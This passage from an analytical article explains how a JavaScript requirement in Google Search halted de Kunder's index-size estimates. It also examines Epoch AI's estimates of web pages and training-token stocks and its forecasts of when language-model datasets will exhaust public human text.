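De Kunder writes on the website that he has received no data from Google since 15 January 2025, and that Google makes it "very difficult to automatically retrieve data". According to SerpApi, a company that copies Google's results and sells them, Google's search pages began that day to require JavaScript, a programming language for code that runs in the visitor's browser. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the change would better protect the search engine against bots and spam (*Google begins requiring JavaScript for Google Search*, 17 January 2025).

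Google (2025) described the system behind this, called SearchGuard, in a lawsuit against SerpApi that December. When a query comes from a source Google doesn't recognise, Google first sends back some JavaScript. An ordinary browser automatically runs it and returns the requested information, but a program that can't do this gets no results. In the study, de Kunder's scripts only searched the text of the results page for the number, which means they couldn't run JavaScript. He doesn't mention SearchGuard, but the date and the way it works leave little doubt that it was the cause.

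SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard by imitating ordinary browsers. Google estimated that SerpApi was sending it hundreds of millions of queries a day, whereas de Kunder's website needed to search for 50 words a day, plus some random words to measure the overlap. According to Silktide, the lawsuit has since ended in dismissal, but Google's terms of service still forbid automated searches of this kind.

The website had recovered from every earlier interruption, including a three-month one in the winter of 2022–23. This time it hadn't resumed by 24 August 2026, when the notice was still up. It had already stopped using two other search engines, Yahoo and Ask, because they no longer showed the total number of results.

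### Access through official services

Google's official service for automated queries, the Custom Search JSON API, gives existing customers 100 free queries a day, which would be enough for the pivot words. However, Google's *Custom Search JSON API* states that the service no longer accepts new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. Google announced the deadline on 20 January 2026, according to Schmalbach's *Google’s Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date*. The replacement that Google recommends covers at most 50 web domains, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the whole index. Customers who need to search the entire web have to ask Google about access and prices, as Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* explains.

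Microsoft shut down the public Bing search APIs on 11 August 2025. Its retirement notice directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, a service that supplies current web information to AI agents while they write answers. The service doesn't give developers the raw search results, according to Neowin.

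## From pages to training tokens: how Epoch AI used the method

Epoch AI has published two very different versions of *Will we run out of data?*, in late 2022 and June 2024. In both, the researchers wanted to know when the largest training datasets for language models would be as big as the supply of public human-written text. They took the number of web pages from de Kunder's website for the 2022 version, but ran the method themselves for the 2024 version and estimated 250 billion pages.

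### One model among five

The 2022 version puts the indexed web at "tens of billions" of pages and assumes that each holds between 500 and 50,000 words. This gives 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words, which corresponds to 20 billion pages at either end. (The results table has a higher range for the same model, 52 trillion to 6,530 trillion.)

The hundredfold range comes entirely from the page length, and the true average is probably near the low end. The high end, 50,000 words, is the length of a short novel. The DMOZ pages of 2006 averaged 478 words, and a sample of 1,000 pages that Epoch AI later examined averaged about 640 tokens, or roughly 510 words.

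The website's figure had little influence on the forecast, because it went into only one of five models of what the researchers called low-quality text:

| Model | What it counts | Median, in trillions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | everything people say or write that a digital device processes | 146,000 |
| Internet users | text that all users put online | 2,010 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 |
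| Indexed web | pages in search engines | 221 |
| Common Crawl | text in a public archive of crawled pages | 96 |
| All five combined | | 741 |

The combined estimate ranged from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words, and the researchers expected datasets to reach this limit between 2030 and 2050.

They based their more alarming forecast, that high-quality text would run out before 2026, on an estimate of the number of words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, not on the size of the web. They assumed that these sources made up 30 to 50% of a good training dataset, as they did in the datasets of the time. For example, if the three sources hold 3.6 trillion words and make up 40% of the total, the whole stock is 9 trillion words, which was the central estimate. The largest datasets already had about 2 trillion. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of this version, Villalobos,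 Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of members of their own team.

### Running the method again

By 2024, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked collections. Epoch AI therefore dropped the separate estimate for books, papers and code, and the number of web pages became the main input.

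Epoch AI used the same formula as van den Bosch and colleagues, with Google's index alone as a proxy for the indexed web. The reference corpus was RefinedWeb, a large dataset of cleaned web pages. The researchers chose 100 pivot words, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of frequency, and got the hit counts from Google's Custom Search JSON API, which Google will close on 1 January 2027. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion. The paper gives a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

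This range shows how much the estimates from single words vary. Their average has a much smaller error. The estimates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A log-normal distribution with a median of 250 billion and a mean of 330 billion has a standard deviation of about 280 billion. Dividing that by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 28 billion, so the choice of words leaves the mean uncertain by only about 55 billion either way.

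But that range would be far too narrow for the true number of pages. If Google's counts were double what they should be for every word, the mean would double too, and the standard error wouldn't reveal the problem. Shared errors of this kind put the average off by 4.5 standard errors in the New York Times test. The published range is wide enough to allow for some shared errors, although it doesn't measure them.

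*Will we run out of data?* attributes its higher result mostly to the API, which reported about twice as many results as Google's search page for the same words. That explains only part of the gap, because half of 250 billion is 125 billion, still 2.5 times the 2011 peak of 49.4 billion. The gap is wider if we compare means, which van den Bosch and colleagues used, since half of Epoch AI's mean is more than three times the peak. The rest could be real growth, a change in how Google estimates hit counts, or an effect of the new reference corpus. It is unclear which of Google's two counts is more accurate. The 400 billion documents mentioned at the antitrust trial are closer to the API-based estimate, but ordinary searches may never reach some of those documents.

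The researchers checked two of the method's assumptions. They computed word frequencies for web pages from different years between 2013 and 2021, and the choice of year changed the estimate by less than 10%. This supports van den Bosch and colleagues' argument that word frequencies change slowly, at least over eight years.

The check on languages is less convincing. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, while another source puts the English share of web content at around 20%. The researchers calculate that if the lower figure is right, the true number of pages is 2.25 times their estimate. This would be correct if the reference corpus had Common Crawl's mix of languages, but RefinedWeb contains only English pages, so the formula gives roughly the number of English pages. If 45% of all pages are in English, 250 billion English pages would mean a total of about 560 billion. Such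 an underestimate could cancel out the doubling from the API.

### How much text a page holds

Epoch AI converts pages to tokens by assuming that the average page has 7,000 bytes of text and the average token has 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The reported median, 510 trillion, is higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range. The range for the number of pages extends much further above 250 billion than below it, which probably raised the result.

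A 7,000-byte page has 1,750 tokens. The 1,000 pages that averaged about 640 tokens came from RefinedWeb, the corpus that supplied the word frequencies. Epoch AI therefore used short pages to estimate how many pages the index holds, then assumed that the indexed pages were 2.7 times as long.

This may have little effect on the estimate. If the extra text is mostly menus and legal notices, it will seldom contain the rarer pivot words, and a later step removes low-quality text anyway. But if it is ordinary prose, it inflates the page count, as long articles did in the New York Times test, and multiplying that count by the longer length counts the extra text twice. At 640 tokens a page, 250 billion pages would hold only 160 trillion tokens.

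### From all text to usable text

Developers filter text for quality before training on it, and Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 40% survives. It then allows for repetition, because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same data several times without much loss. According to the summary of the 2024 version, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, repetition multiplies the effective stock by two to five.

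With the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (20% and 3.2 times), the calculation is:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's headline figure for this effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The forecast also needs a growth rate for training datasets, which have historically grown by a factor of 2.4 (0.38 orders of magnitude) a year. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Growth at that rate from Llama 3's dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027 and 400 trillion at the beginning of 2028.

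Epoch AI combined this trend with a projection from computing power. The usual rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under this rule, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens has 20 trillion parameters and needs about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI gives this figure as the limit and expected developers to reach it in 2028. Its 80% range for full use of the stock is 2026 to 2032.

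Once developers have used all the available data, they could still train larger models on it. The researchers estimate that this could keep progress going for another three to six years, at a falling rate. They also expect other kinds of data and more efficient training to help.

### What an error in the page count does to the date

The effective stock is proportional to the number of pages, so a count that is twice too high makes the stock twice too large. Datasets grow exponentially and would use up the extra amount quickly:

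shift in years = log₁₀(size of the error) / 0.38

A twofold error would move the date by 0.30 / 0.38, or about 0.8 years, and a tenfold error by 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6 years. If Google's index had 50 billion pages instead of 250 billion, datasets would reach the limit 1.8 years earlier. With 400 billion pages, they would reach it about half a year later. Even an error as large as the 23-fold jump in de Kunder's series in the winter of 2014–15 would move the date by 3.6 years.

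In a similar example, Epoch AI says that adding private text from social media and messaging apps could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, roughly three times its upper estimate for the indexed web. It says this would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. The formula gives 1.3 years for a threefold increase.

The result assumes that datasets keep growing at the historical rate, and Epoch AI's estimates of that rate have changed:

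| Estimate of dataset growth | Growth per year | Shift from a twofold error | Shift from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version | 1.7 times | 1.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 2024 version | 2.4 times | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's trend page, December 2026 | 3.7 times | 0.5 years | 1.8 years |

If growth slowed to 10% a year, a twofold error would move the date by more than seven years.

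The way developers train their models can affect the date of full use as much as a tenfold error in the number of pages. Many train smaller models on more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation uses ten times as much data. Epoch AI calculated that this would move the date of full use from 2028 to 2025, while five times as many tokens per parameter would move it to 2027.

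### Two checks that don't use hit counts

Common Crawl has collected pages from 75 billion different addresses, a figure that is counted rather than extrapolated. At 1,750 tokens a page, these pages hold about 130 trillion tokens. Google may leave out many of them, so the count isn't strictly a minimum for Google's index, but it suggests that the 20 billion pages implied by the 2022 version are too few for the public web.

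The other check gives 3,100 trillion tokens. It divides the amount of text that people put online in a reference year by the number of internet users that year, then multiplies the result by the total number of years that people have spent as internet users. The researchers tested the model on the growth of Reddit posts, and it fitted well. This supports the shape of the growth curve but not the amount of text per person, which is the most uncertain input. The model also includes text that search engines don't index, so its estimate should be higher than one for the indexed web alone.

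The estimate of 510 trillion lies between the two, as it should. Because those two figures differ by a factor of 24, they are a weak check on the number of pages, but they still narrow the date to a period of 3.6 years.

### Why the index doesn't seem to grow

The researchers were surprised that the nine-year series showed no lasting growth, since the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. But even 2.6% a year adds only 26% over nine years, too little to show up in this series. They also cite internet traffic, which grew by 24% a year in 2016, but traffic is a poor guide to the number of pages because it rises when people watch more video.

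They suggest three explanations. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may be capping the size of its index to save money or for engineering reasons, which fits Nayak's testimony that the index shrank for a time as pages became larger. Or the estimates may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. A method that relies mostly on English words would be especially likely to miss this growth.

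The researchers treat the swings as real changes in the size of the index and don't consider that Google may have changed how it reports hit counts. Their forecast hardly depends on which explanation is right. If the stock of text had grown by 7% a year, as the 2022 version estimated, it would have been 31% larger after four years, which would move the forecast date by about 0.3 years.

### The forecast in the news

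News reports usually gave the date, sometimes without its range. Fortune (2024) and PBS published the same story in June 2024, reporting that Epoch AI expected public text to run out in "two to eight years". The PBS headline gave only the early end, "as early as 2026". The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that high-quality text could run out "as soon as 2026". This was the 2022 forecast, based on books, papers and code.

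Other accounts included the uncertainty. According to Data Stewards, Stanford University's annual AI Index report cited projections of 2026 to 2032. Silicon Canals gave the estimate of 300 trillion tokens with its full range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

### Where the projection stands in late 2026

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised its estimate of the stock since 2024. The summary of *Will we run out of data?* still gave 300 trillion tokens in May 2026. The growth estimate has changed to 3.7 times a year, from a page where Epoch AI tracks datasets going back to 2010.

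The largest datasets developers have disclosed are still far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion. Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, but these included images as well as text, and some came from public Facebook and Instagram posts. DeepSeek reports training DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion.

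Training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly the historical rate. At that rate, the largest datasets would have reached about 85 trillion tokens by April 2026, but the disclosed sizes have stayed between 30 and 40 trillion since the spring of 2025. This doesn't prove that growth has stopped, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the dataset sizes of their leading models.

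OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, may already have been trained on much more text. Epoch AI estimates 150 trillion tokens, since OpenAI published the model's computing time but not the number of tokens. That would be half the effective stock if all the text were human-written, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it was.

Computing power is closer to the forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A model trained by the 20-token rule would use up the stock at 100 times that amount. Computation for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that level in mid-2028.

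Dataset size has also become a worse measure of how much human text a model uses. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, but other models had generated more than 8 trillion of those as training data. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-generated data, which is a better figure to compare with Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. If such datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from June 2026, they would reach the size of that stock in early 2029.
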